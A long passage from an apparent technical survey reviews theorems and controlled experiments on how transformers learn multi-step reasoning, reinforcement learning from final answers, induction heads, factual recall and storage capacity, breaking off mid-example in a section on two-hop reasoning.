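Some tasks have stages, and the model has to notice when one ends. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies finding a path in a tree. The prompt lists the edges in random order, the root and a goal node. Going up from the goal to the root is easy because every node has only one parent, but going down is harder because a node can have several children. In the forward task, which asks for the path from the root to the goal, the model therefore first writes the path from the goal to the root and then writes it in reverse.

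Yang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with two heads can learn this. The first head finds the next node, and the second tracks the direction. For example, a tree might have root 1, goal 4 and edges 1→2, 1→3 and 3→4. Each entry in the prompt has a place for a parent, a place for a child and a direction signal. The parent place is empty in the entries for the root and the goal. The edges and the root carry the forward signal, and the goal carries the backward signal.

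| Step | Current node | Entry the first head reads | Pair it writes | Signal from the second head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | edge 3→4 | 4, 3 | backward |
| 2 | 3 | edge 1→3 | 3, 1 | backward |
| 3 | 1 | written pair 3, 1 | 1, 3 | forward |
| 4 | 3 | written pair 4, 3 | 3, 4 | forward |

The first head finds an entry with the current node in second place and writes that entry's two nodes in reverse order. On the way up, it gives more weight to entries with the forward signal, which are the original edges. On the way down, it gives more weight to entries with the backward signal, which are the pairs it wrote earlier. The path written on the way up therefore records which child to choose at each node on the way down.

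The second head's scores cause the switch at the root. An entry gets one point if its parent place is empty and one if the current node is in its second place. During the climb, it also gains about a quarter of a point for a backward signal or loses as much for a forward one. At node 3, the goal's entry scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the root's entry scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the signal stays backward. At node 1, the root's entry also matches the current node and scores 1.75, which is higher than any backward entry's score. The head then copies the root entry's forward signal, and the model switches from climbing to descending.

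In this proof, the six trainable attention matrices all start at zero and are trained together, so the two heads divide the work without a training schedule that assigns their roles. However, the output and value matrices are fixed, and the training data include every correct step. The model trains on complete binary trees but also works on trees of other shapes if their nodes come from the same vocabulary. According to the theorem's upper bounds, reducing the training loss to a tenth takes about 10 times as many updates for the upward path alone and about 32 times as many for the full task.

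The same kind of analysis extends to numerical data. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to predict step by step from the nearest examples in its prompt.

### Chains of continuous vectors

A written step commits the model to one token. In a continuous chain of thought, the model instead feeds its output vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. In a graph problem, one vector can be a weighted sum of several node embeddings, so the model can follow several paths at once. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a two-layer transformer develops this ability while learning which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node in a directed graph.

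The training data include only one correct path per graph. At each stage, the model produces some unlabelled continuous steps and then learns to predict the next node on the path. The analysis tracks a single number, μ, which measures how strongly attention picks edges that start from nodes already reached. If μ is zero, the model ignores the graph. If μ is very large, the model favours nodes with many incoming edges and effectively drops the others, which may include the one on the correct path.

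Under gradient flow, μ changes at a rate proportional to

d* − F(μ)

Here d* is the number of edges from the nodes reached so far to the next node on the path, and F(μ) is the average of this number over all nodes, weighted by the model's predictions. As μ grows, the prediction shifts towards nodes with more of these edges, and F rises. If some other node has more of these edges than the next node on the path, F eventually reaches d* and μ stops growing. The model then keeps several paths with comparable weights. If the next node has the most of these edges, or if the loss rewards all reachable nodes equally, μ grows without limit.

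The proof assumes that the first layer already copies the edges correctly, that the previous continuous steps are right, and that attention has no softmax. In an experiment with an ordinary two-layer transformer, the measured counterpart of μ levelled off after about 125 passes over the data, and the final model was 96.2 percent accurate on test graphs.

### How much the supplied steps give away

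A common objection to these proofs is that the training data supply correct steps, in a format that makes each one easy. If parity depends on an unknown set of 32 bits out of 64, for example, a model trained only on the answers has to find that set among about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. Training on the steps of the binary tree reduces this to finding 31 pairs, each among at most 4,371 candidates. The model still has to discover which positions matter, but the designer of the steps has already divided the problem into parts small enough to learn.

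Steps that combine more earlier values are much harder to learn. According to *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026), the number of examples needed to learn a step that depends on r of m earlier values is proportional to m^(2(r−1)). With 64 values, this factor is about 4,100 for a step that combines two bits, in line with Kim and Suzuki's d², but about 69 billion for a step that combines four. Leaving out x₉ and x₁₀ in the example above would therefore remove most of the benefit.

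The order of the steps matters less. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned parities of k hidden bits out of 100, with k between 50 and 90, from running tallies. When every example used the same order, the number of examples needed hardly depended on k. When the order varied randomly between examples, that number grew almost in proportion to k, but it was still much smaller than without steps.

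Several of the theorems also depend less on training that supplies the correct steps. Kim and Suzuki's result without teacher forcing shows that a model can learn while relying on its own earlier steps, but the loss still compares each of them with the correct value. In Huang and colleagues' self-training, the model labels the longer chains itself, but it has already learned the basic step from correct examples. Zhu and colleagues' model is trained on demonstrations that each show one path and learns to follow several, but each demonstration still supplies a correct next node.

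*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* removes the steps in stages and shows that the model may also need them only during training. For k = 4, the first stage includes all the steps and trains the first layer to compute pairs. The second stage replaces x₉ and x₁₀ with zeros, so the second layer has to use the first layer's results. For parity, then, the main benefit of the steps is the training signal rather than the extra computation at test time.

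None of these results shows that a model can work out useful intermediate steps on its own when it sees only final answers. For parity with many hidden bits, Kim and Suzuki's lower bound is evidence that gradient-based training alone usually cannot find them. For other tasks, easier problems in the training data can replace supplied steps, as in Wang and colleagues' curriculum. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that a transformer can also learn step-by-step reasoning from rewards for the final answer if enough of the training examples are simple.

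## Proofs about reinforcement learning from the final answer

Most of the training in the previous section required someone to supply correct steps. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own steps, and training may check only the final answer. This suits subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check answers.

### Policy gradient

The standard method is policy gradient. For a prompt x, the model samples a chain of steps y₁, …, y_T. The chain earns a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then increases the average reward J by moving the weights θ in the direction

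∇J(θ) = E[r · Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

where p is the model's probability for each step, given everything before it, and the average E runs over prompts and sampled chains. The term ∇ log p is the direction that makes a step more likely, so a chain with the right answer makes all of its own steps more likely. Many practical versions subtract the average reward from r, which makes the steps of wrong chains less likely.

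This formula does not score individual steps. If a chain includes useless steps but still reaches the right answer, those steps become more likely too. Long correct chains are also rare at first. A model that finds the right step one time in five gets ten steps right in a row about once in ten million attempts. And if there are only two possible answers, half of all random chains earn the reward. It is therefore puzzling that such feedback can teach a model a reliable procedure.

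### Two ways to reach the end of a chain

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues analyse a case of this in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. Their prompts list the edges of two separate chains of n nodes each, in any order, followed by a starting node. The model must name the last node of the chain that contains the starting node. For example, if the chains are 1→2→3→4 and 5→6→7→8 and the starting node is 2, the answer is 4. The model writes one node at a time until it writes 4 or 8, and it earns the reward if that node is the answer.

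If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth can answer immediately for all chain lengths, because the task is at least as hard as tracking five shuffled objects. A fixed number of written steps is not enough either. But a one-layer transformer that writes as many steps as it needs can solve the task almost perfectly. At each step, it attends to the edge that leaves the current node and writes the node at the other end.

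A much worse procedure earns practically the same reward. A model that usually steps back, sometimes steps forward and almost never switches to the other chain eventually reaches the right end. If it steps back nine times out of ten in the example, it writes 200 nodes on average, instead of two, to get from 2 to 4. The reward does not depend on the length of the route, so it does not directly favour the short one.

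### Why training selects the short route

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that policy gradient nevertheless leads to the short route. Their model has one layer, no softmax in its attention and a fixed value matrix. Training follows gradient flow with exact gradients and changes only the attention matrix. Because the starting weights treat all nodes alike, only three numbers in this matrix matter: the attention from a node to the edge that leaves it, to the edge that enters it and to every other edge. These numbers determine how likely the model is to step forward, step back or jump elsewhere. The proof assumes that the starting model already steps forward somewhat more often than back and has a noticeable chance of switching chains.

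The proof considers whether the model ever makes a "long jump", which changes its distance from the end by at least two steps. After a long jump, the symmetry of the two chains makes both ends equally likely. The probability of the right answer is therefore

S = (1 − h) · S₀ + h/2

where h is the probability of at least one long jump and S₀ is the probability of reaching the right end if there is none. To do better than chance, the model has to reach the end before it makes a long jump. Every step brings another chance of one, and a step back adds at least two steps to the route. Long routes therefore earn less on average, although the reward doesn't measure length, and training shifts probability towards forward steps.

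This also explains why the theorem requires a starting model that sometimes switches chains. A model that never left its chain would always get the right answer, however much it wandered, so training would have nothing to correct.

### How much of the data must be easy

The same reasoning shows why long problems alone teach the model almost nothing. Suppose, for simplicity, that each step makes a long jump with probability j and otherwise goes forward. From k steps away, the model is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − j)ᵏ. A small decrease in j raises this probability by (k/2)(1 − j)ᵏ⁻¹ times the decrease. With j = 0.2, this factor is 0.8 for k = 2, 0.14 for k = 20 and about 0.00000001 for k = 100.

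Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two theorems about this. In the first, a share c of the training prompts starts within a fixed number of steps from the end. After training for a time of order n²/(cε²), the model steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε, even on test problems longer than any in training. Any fixed c above zero is enough, but reducing it from 10 percent to 1 percent multiplies the time bound by ten.

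The guarantee applies to each step separately. With ε = 0.01, it ensures only a 37 percent chance of taking 100 forward steps in a row. Making ε proportional to 1/n solves this problem but raises the time bound to order n⁴. The proof also requires all the other training prompts to be hard, meaning that they start at least a fixed fraction of n from the end. In experiments, however, the model also learned from problems of intermediate length.

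In the second theorem, all the training prompts are hard in this sense. The model's behaviour then stays almost the same for a time exponential in n. Larger samples would not help, because the theorem already assumes training uses the exact gradient. Easy questions have a similar role in Wang and colleagues' theorems on supervised training.

### Tests on small and large models

To test the theory, Ran-Milo and colleagues first trained one-layer models without most of the simplifications, starting from random weights close to zero. With chains of 4, 8 and 12 nodes, the models solved at least 99.3 percent of test problems and took the direct route in at least 94.2 percent. They trained one model for 12-node chains only on problems that started at most four steps from the end. It solved every test problem by the direct route, including those that needed 11 steps.

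They then trained two language models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on systems of equations with 15 variables. Each variable was 0 or 1 and depended on up to two others. The reward depended only on the final answer and the output format. In every test problem, the longest path from a known value to the answer had 14 steps.

| Path length in training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
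|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, so the models trained only on the hardest problems learned almost nothing. The mixtures' greater variety does not explain the difference. In a control experiment, both training sets had three levels of difficulty and the same share of the hardest problems. Accuracy was 96.8 percent when the other two levels were easier and 52.9 percent when they were almost as hard.

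The theorem allows all the training problems to be easy, yet language models trained only on very easy problems failed on the hard ones. Perhaps hard systems of equations require something that very easy ones do not, whereas every step along a simple chain is the same.

### When problems get longer in jumps

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* analyses which mixtures of easy and hard problems work best. The task is state tracking, as in the previous section. The model's MLP can already apply any single action, but training has to teach the attention to select the next one. With only the final reward, the model can learn to solve chains up to a certain length C, which depends on the strength of the MLP's weights. For chains longer than 2C, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small in the length of the chain, though supervised training on the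 steps still works.

Training on a mixture of lengths overcomes this barrier, and the training time depends on the gaps between the lengths. If each length is at most a constant multiple of the previous one, progress on one length makes the next learnable before training stalls. If the gaps are much larger, training on the short problems keeps sharpening the attention after the model has mastered them, but the reward for the next length plateaus for a long time before rising abruptly. If C is 10 and there are d possible values, the plateau's duration contains a factor of d⁹ for large gaps, but at most about d^0.67 when each length is twice the previous one.

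### Rewarding every step

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with a process reward, which gives feedback on each step, to supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The paper's one-layer transformer computes the parity, AND or OR of k hidden bits through a binary tree like Kim and Suzuki's, in which each operation combines two bits.

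They prove that with a process reward, a single update teaches the model the whole tree. Like the idealised form of Adam, the update uses only signs, here with step size η. For parity, if a step has m positions to choose from, its attention to each of the two right ones becomes

½ / (1 + (m − 2)e^(−2η)/2)

With m = 64 and η = 4, each of the two right positions gets 0.495 of the attention after the update, compared with 0.016 before. Together they get 99 percent.

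The model can learn all the steps at once because the reward for each step depends on whether it follows correctly from what the model wrote before it. Suppose the last step of a parity problem should multiply x₉ and x₁₀, and the model has written the wrong value for x₉. The last step is still rewarded if it correctly multiplies the two written values. Supervised fine-tuning compares the last step with the worked solution, so without teacher forcing the model can't learn this step until it has learned x₉ and x₁₀.

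| Training | Feedback on each step | Result for parity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with teacher forcing | Does it match the worked solution? | All levels of the tree in one update |
| Supervised, without teacher forcing | Does it match the worked solution? | One level per update |
| Reinforcement, process reward | Does it follow from the model's own earlier steps? | All levels in one update |
| Reinforcement, final reward | None | Almost no useful gradient |

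Lyu and colleagues therefore caution against attributing such differences to reinforcement learning or supervised learning itself. Reinforcement learning can also proceed step by step if a process reward compares steps with values computed from the original input. Their theorem assumes exact gradients. This matters for updates that use only the signs of gradient entries, because sampling noise can reverse the sign of a small entry.

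### What a curriculum saves

Another way to make the final reward useful is to start with part of the problem. In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) study tasks in which each step selects one of about d items and applies a known operation to it. The starting model selects each allowed item with equal probability, so on a task with k steps it finds the right chain with probability of order 1/d^(k+1). The extra factor of 1/d arises because the model must also stop at the right moment.

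They consider two kinds of curriculum. One first rewards the right result after one step, then after two, and so on. The other provides the correct beginning of the chain and gradually shortens it. Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem compares these costs:

| Training | Samples needed | For d = 8 and k = 3, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer to the full task | At least d^(2k+2) | 16.8 million |
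| Either curriculum | At most (k + 1)d² | 256 |

Without a curriculum, the right first choice raises the chance of a reward by only about 1/d^(k+1), since the model will probably go wrong later. Telling this increase apart from sampling noise takes about d^(2k+2) samples. With a curriculum, the right choice raises the chance by about 1/d at every stage, so each of the k + 1 stages takes about d² samples. In a simulation of parity with eight bits, three of them hidden, training took 76 samples with either curriculum and 1,600,076 without one.

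The comparison favours the curricula in two ways. First, they receive extra information, because one gets rewards for correct intermediate results and the other starts from correct partial chains. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' task, by contrast, training on the short problems requires only their final answers. Second, the lower bound applies to a single update of plain gradient descent, whereas the curricula make k + 1 updates.

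The gains from a curriculum were much smaller when Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on number puzzles, mathematics and planning problems. They measured how often at least one of K attempts was right, averaged over values of K from 1 to 256. This score rose from 13.4 percent before training to 26.9 percent after training without a curriculum, 29.0 percent with gradually longer chains and 28.5 percent with gradually shorter hints. On mathematics, training with hints did worse than training without a curriculum.

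### Whether reinforcement learning creates the skill

All of these theorems concern one-layer transformers on artificial tasks, and each assumes that the starting model already has part of the skill.

| Analysis | What the starting model already has | What training adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | A slight preference for forward steps | Reliable forward steps |
| *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum* | Every single action | Finding the right action for each step |
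| Lyu and colleagues | The two-bit operation, and attention limited to the previous level | Finding the right two positions |
| Bu and colleagues | The operation for each step, and an even choice among allowed items | Choosing the right item |

The proofs therefore show how reinforcement learning strengthens and combines abilities the model already has. The effect on long problems can still be large. A model that steps forward 60 percent of the time takes 20 forward steps in a row about once in 27,000 attempts. If it steps forward 99 percent of the time, it does so in 82 percent of attempts.

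Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent. In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a kind of solution that starts with zero probability stays at zero. This fits the policy gradient formula, which uses only chains that the model has sampled. But different problems share the same weights, so learning from one can affect another. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem, success on short chains also makes long chains more likely, even if the model has never completed a long one in training. Whether this is a new skill depends on whether reliably combining familiar steps counts as one.

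In other cases the model can already produce the complete solution before reinforcement learning begins. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples included a running tally, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to write correct tallies, but did so only about a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed the answer. Their most likely output was therefore a guess, which was right about half the time. Reinforcement learning raised this accuracy to 100 percent after a few updates.

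The improvement is fast because tallies are always right and guesses are right half the time. If the model retrains on its own correct outputs, the odds of a tally double each round, from 1:3 to 2:3 and then 4:3. Even if only one output in a thousand contained a tally, about ten rounds would make tallies as common as guesses. But when Tsilivis and colleagues began reinforcement learning too early, the models sometimes wrote longer outputs without learning to solve the task.

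Ran-Milo and colleagues' one-layer experiments are the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can create a step as well as strengthen it. Those models started from almost random weights, with no built-in bias toward forward steps. On short problems, a random chain often ends at the right node, so training has something to reinforce. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the bias exists before training begins.

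## Controlled experiments on induction heads and facts

Controlled experiments test the theorems on transformers trained in the ordinary way, with all the weights changing at once. If two training runs differ in only one respect, that difference must have caused any reliable change in the results. The same cause may matter less in training on web text, which differs from the artificial data in many ways.

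### From single tokens to pairs

In an early experiment of this kind, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, 2024) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on random Markov chains. Each sequence had 100 tokens, usually from an alphabet of two or three letters, and its own random table of transition probabilities, which the model had to estimate from the prompt.

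Suppose the prompt is A B A B A B A. Four of the seven tokens are A, so a model that counts single tokens slightly favours A. A model that counts pairs favours B, because B followed A all three times. If every transition table is equally likely in advance, the best estimate of the probability that B comes next is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8, where the added 1 and 2 account for the small number of observations.

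Training went through three stages. The model first gave all letters the same probability, then predicted from single-token counts, and after a long plateau switched quickly to pair counts. By then its two layers showed the attention patterns of an induction head. Ten runs with different random seeds showed the same stages at slightly different times. A one-layer transformer never switched to pair counts.

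Edelman and colleagues tested whether single-token counting helps or hinders learning to count pairs. They changed the training data so that both letters were equally common in the long run, which made counting single tokens useless. Models trained on these data learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data, so the simpler solution seems to delay the better one. In Wang and colleagues' curriculum, easy questions helped because every hard question contained them, but counting single tokens is not a step in counting pairs.

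The experiment does not fully isolate this effect, because the faster learning may have two causes. Edelman and colleagues also calculated the first gradient steps in a reduced model. There, making the letters equally common removes an early preference for attending to the current token, which favours single-token counting, but it also makes the second layer's gradient point more directly at the correct matches.

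The same calculation also predicted something less obvious, that the first layer would at first favour tokens an odd number of places back, although only the previous token is useful. The full transformers showed this pattern shortly before the loss dropped. This pattern also fits the earlier two-letter example for Nichani and colleagues' theorem, where the signal was zero two places back but not one or three places back.

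Unlike the transformer, the reduced model has little or no plateau at single-token counting, even though it can represent that solution. The proof that two gradient steps are enough to learn pair counting also requires different training data for the second step. In 2024, therefore, experiments supported the delay but no one had proved it. *How Transformers Get Rich* later proved a similar delay for a different simple rule. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the earlier work assumed unlimited data and so did not establish what happens when a model sees the same few chains repeatedly.

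### Supplying parts of the circuit

An induction head needs several parts, and a training curve alone cannot show which part delays the others. To test this, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a method they called clamping. They fixed some of a network's internal activations at their ideal values from the start of training, so the network had to learn only the remaining parts.

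Each of their prompts contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two images again. The labels changed randomly between prompts, so the model had to find the answer in the prompt. The training data used 50 characters and five labels. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs.

Without clamping, accuracy stayed near 50 percent for a while and then jumped to 99.99 percent. During this plateau, the model split its probability between the two labels in the prompt, as Reddy's network did. The trained model also worked on characters it had never seen.

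For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues used a single head in the second layer:

| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token, in one head | Everything else | Almost the same curve |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying to the output | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
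| Copying to the output | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying to the output | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying to the output | Smooth decline |

The plateau therefore comes from an interaction among three parts: the first layer copies the previous token, the second layer finds the match, and the model copies the label to the output. Each part is fairly easy to learn when the other two already work. Researchers had often assumed that copying to the output was easy and that only the first two parts mattered.

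The full circuit formed later when the data had more characters or more labels. With more characters, matching took longer to learn but copying to the output did not, while with more labels, copying took longer and matching did not.

The reduced model of Muşat and colleagues, published a year later, represents the same three parts by the numbers α, β and γ, each of which speeds up the others. This supports Singh and colleagues' explanation. But the model's waiting time depends only on the number of pairs in the prompt, not on the number of possible labels. A single number controls the copying of all labels, so the model leaves out a delay that the experiment found.

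The trained networks also differed from the textbook circuit. Several second-layer heads did the same job. The strongest head alone reached about 98 percent accuracy, and so did the other heads when it was removed. Networks trained with only one second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly. In the textbook circuit, the second layer uses the first layer's output only to decide where to attend. When Singh and colleagues kept the second layer's attention unchanged and removed the first layer's output, accuracy fell to 55 percent. Some first-layer heads therefore also helped carry the labels, a role the one-head theorems do not describe.

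Clamping makes the remaining parts slightly easier to learn, which limits how precisely we can interpret the table. This happens because Singh and colleagues supplied a perfect first layer by keeping the copied tokens separate from the original ones, whereas a real transformer adds both to the same vector. The prompts also had only two pairs each, so these experiments do not test how the delay grows with prompt length.

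### Repetition and the sudden drop

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) measured how the length of the plateau depends on the data. They began with a simple task in which the input is a list of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the answer is a fixed linear function of one of them. The model has to learn both the function and which vector to attend to.

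At first the relevant vector gets only 1/T of the attention, so the function improves slowly. As in the reduced models of the induction head, each part then speeds up the other. For a reduced model with two numbers, Zucchet and colleagues derive a plateau of about

½ √d · T · ln(ε √d · T)

where ε is the fraction by which the loss must fall before the plateau counts as over.

Repetition shortens this plateau in two ways. If the relevant vector appears B times in the same prompt, it starts with B times the attention, and the plateau is about B times shorter. This agrees with the theorem on repeated pairs in *Invariant Learning Dynamics*.

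The other kind of repetition occurs across prompts. Suppose the relevant vector is the same one in a share p of the prompts. The model learns the right output for this vector early, so it learns to attend to the right position sooner, which helps with all the other vectors too. In the reduced model, this divides the length of the plateau by √(p²d + (1 − p)²). With d = 256 and p = 0.2, the plateau is about 3.3 times shorter.

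Full transformers also showed a plateau and a sudden drop, but the plateau grew at different rates. The table gives the fitted exponents. An exponent of 2 means that doubling the quantity makes the plateau four times as long.

| Setting | Exponent for dimension or vocabulary size | Exponent for prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced model, simulated | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Two-layer transformer, same kind of task, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |
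| Four-layer transformer, induction-head task | 0.79 | 2.25 |

The optimiser accounts for part of the difference. In a one-layer transformer with one head, the exponent for prompt length was 1.07 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.57 with Adam. Adam was also faster overall, and almost 100 times faster on the hardest versions of the task.

In the induction-head task, each prompt lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long, which is close to the factor of four predicted by Muşat and colleagues' quadratic law. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is high because two attention layers have to learn together, which is also how the quadratic law arises. But that law assumes plain gradient flow, and the optimiser can change these exponents a lot, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

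Repetition within prompts made the induction head appear up to about four times sooner, and repetition across prompts up to about twice as soon. Both figures come from tests on prompts without repetition, so the models had not just memorised the repeated items. But too much repetition led to worse solutions. If the relevant pair appears several times in most prompts, a model can choose the most frequent answer instead of looking up the right one. This resembles the positional shortcut of Kawata and colleagues. The theory of the plateau predicts how fast the training loss falls, but not which of two solutions the model learns.

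### How a model learns about invented people

To study factual recall, researchers often train models on biographies of invented people, so that a model cannot know anything about them beforehand. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used AdamW to train an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on such biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The biographies varied in wording and attribute order. The tests used sentence patterns the model had never seen for that person, so memorizing whole sentences was not enough.

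The model quickly learned which values each attribute can have and how common they are. The loss then plateaued at the level achievable from this information without any facts about individual people, which is about 6.8 per attribute for the lists of values used here. After this plateau, the model gradually learned the facts about each person. Nichani and colleagues proved the same order for their one-layer model, which learns the relation before the subject. The stages also appeared in a recurrent network without ordinary attention, so they are not specific to transformers.

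The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. The theorem's equations give the same result, because with twice as many people, each appears half as often and the weights for each grow half as fast.

To find out what changes during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at different points in training. They trained a new model from the same starting weights but made it use the saved patterns. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the first model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from very early in training than with patterns from before training, probably because early attention goes to the words that identify the attribute instead of to the name.

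Attention to the relation can therefore hinder learning about the subject. The analysis by Nichani and colleagues leaves out this competition because its attention has no softmax, so attending to one token does not reduce attention to another.

### Frequent people help with rare ones

Some people appear in real text far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the frequency of the i-th person proportional to 1/i^a, so that a = 0 gives equal frequencies. The plateau was shortest for a between 0.6 and 0.8. The model learns from the frequent people where to find a name and how to use it, and can then apply this to everyone else. But it sees the rare people less often, so their facts take longer to learn after the plateau. Uneven data therefore helped most when training was short or there were many people.

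The best results came from changing the data during training. The model first trained on only some of the people, which shortened the plateau, and then on all of them equally often. With 128,000 people, it reached 94.9 percent accuracy. As a check, Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on only 83,000 people. It recalled 97.7 percent of their attributes, which is only about 63 percent of the attributes of all 128,000.

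Here the experiment contradicts the model of Nichani and colleagues, in which every subject has its own attention weight, so learning to attend to a frequent subject does not directly help with a rare one. The model of Vural and colleagues fits better because a single trigger vector marks every informative token, and all of these tokens contribute to learning to attend to that vector.

### Adding new people

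Zucchet and colleagues then took a model that had learned facts about 64,000 people and trained it further on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of its knowledge of the original people while learning very little about the new ones. It lost more when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

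The attention patterns hardly changed during this further training, so damage to the stored facts is the more likely cause. A small MLP without attention also lost old associations quickly when it had to learn new ones, which supports this explanation. Further training on people the model had seen only rarely did not have this effect, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50 to almost 70 percent.

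Theorems that assume orthogonal embeddings cannot explain this damage, because in that setting adding a new subject leaves the stored links of all the old subjects unchanged. Overlapping embeddings make interference possible, but the capacity theorems cover only how many pairs a matrix can hold at once, not the order in which it learns them.

As soon as the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it also became overconfident about people who weren't in it. For example, it gave a new person a particular employer instead of spreading its probability according to how common each employer was, though it was less confident than about people in the training data. In the hallucination stage that Nichani and colleagues describe, by contrast, the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With orthogonal embeddings, an unknown name would have no stored links, and the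 model would continue to spread its probability. Invented people share first and last names, however, so a new name can resemble ones from training.

### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used similar biographies to measure how much a model can store. They trained versions of GPT-2 with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 20 million people. They used the loss on names and attributes to calculate the minimum number of bits each model must have stored.

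A person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits. With a million people, recording which names occur adds about 7.3 bits per person, for a total of roughly 55 million bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a model with around 30 million parameters could learn nearly all of this information. Deep and shallow models stored about the same amount per parameter, except that single-layer models stored slightly less.

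This agrees with the theorem that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, though the theorem does not predict the number of bits per parameter. Models without any MLP layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter, as expected from Nichani and colleagues' proof that attention parameters can hold facts too. Rounding each trained weight to 8 bits caused almost no loss, so the facts took up about a quarter of the space in the rounded weights. Rounding to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

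Storage also depends on training, which the capacity theorems leave out. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter, and removing the MLPs reduced that amount by a factor of more than 1.5. A smaller model therefore needs more exposures to each fact to learn the same number of facts. Vural and colleagues' theorem gives a similar trade-off between network size and the number of training examples.

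Irrelevant text had a larger effect. When seven-eighths of the training text was irrelevant and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. When a special token was placed in front of the useful texts, they stored half as much. Web text also mixes useful and irrelevant material, so 2 bits per parameter is probably too high an estimate for rare facts in a model trained on it.

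Later measurements show that the constant depends on what the model has to store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels in another family of transformers and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines Allen-Zhu and Li's figure with that of Morris and colleagues into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. According to work cited in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), passing the text through the same layers several times does not raise the limit.

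Allen-Zhu and Li found that stating the same facts in many different ways did not reduce the number a model could store, and sometimes increased it. But *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) trains a 35-million-parameter model on the same facts written both as biographies and as questions with answers, and finds that the two formats compete for the model's capacity. The model answered nearly all the questions correctly but learned the biographies less well as a result. A model may therefore store a fact separately for each format, at least in part, if the formats differ enough.

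Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the proportional law in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They searched for the smallest transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, and found that the number of facts grew exponentially with the transformer's dimension. This growth cannot continue indefinitely if the vocabulary, depth and weight precision stay fixed. The number of weights then grows at most with the square of the dimension, and the counting argument described earlier limits the facts to what those weights can hold. The vocabulary matters because giving each subject its own token also gives it its own embedding. The embedding table then grows with the number of facts and can store some of them.

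## Controlled experiments on two-hop reasoning from the prompt

When both premises of a two-hop question are in the prompt, a model can answer with two lookups in a row. In 2025, Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task and tracked its attention patterns as its answers improved from guesses to nearly perfect.

### Guessing among the ends

Each prompt lists five chains of two premises in mixed order, followed by the source entity of one chain. A premise is a pair of tokens, so A B means that A leads to B. With only two chains, a prompt might be

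D E A B B C E F A

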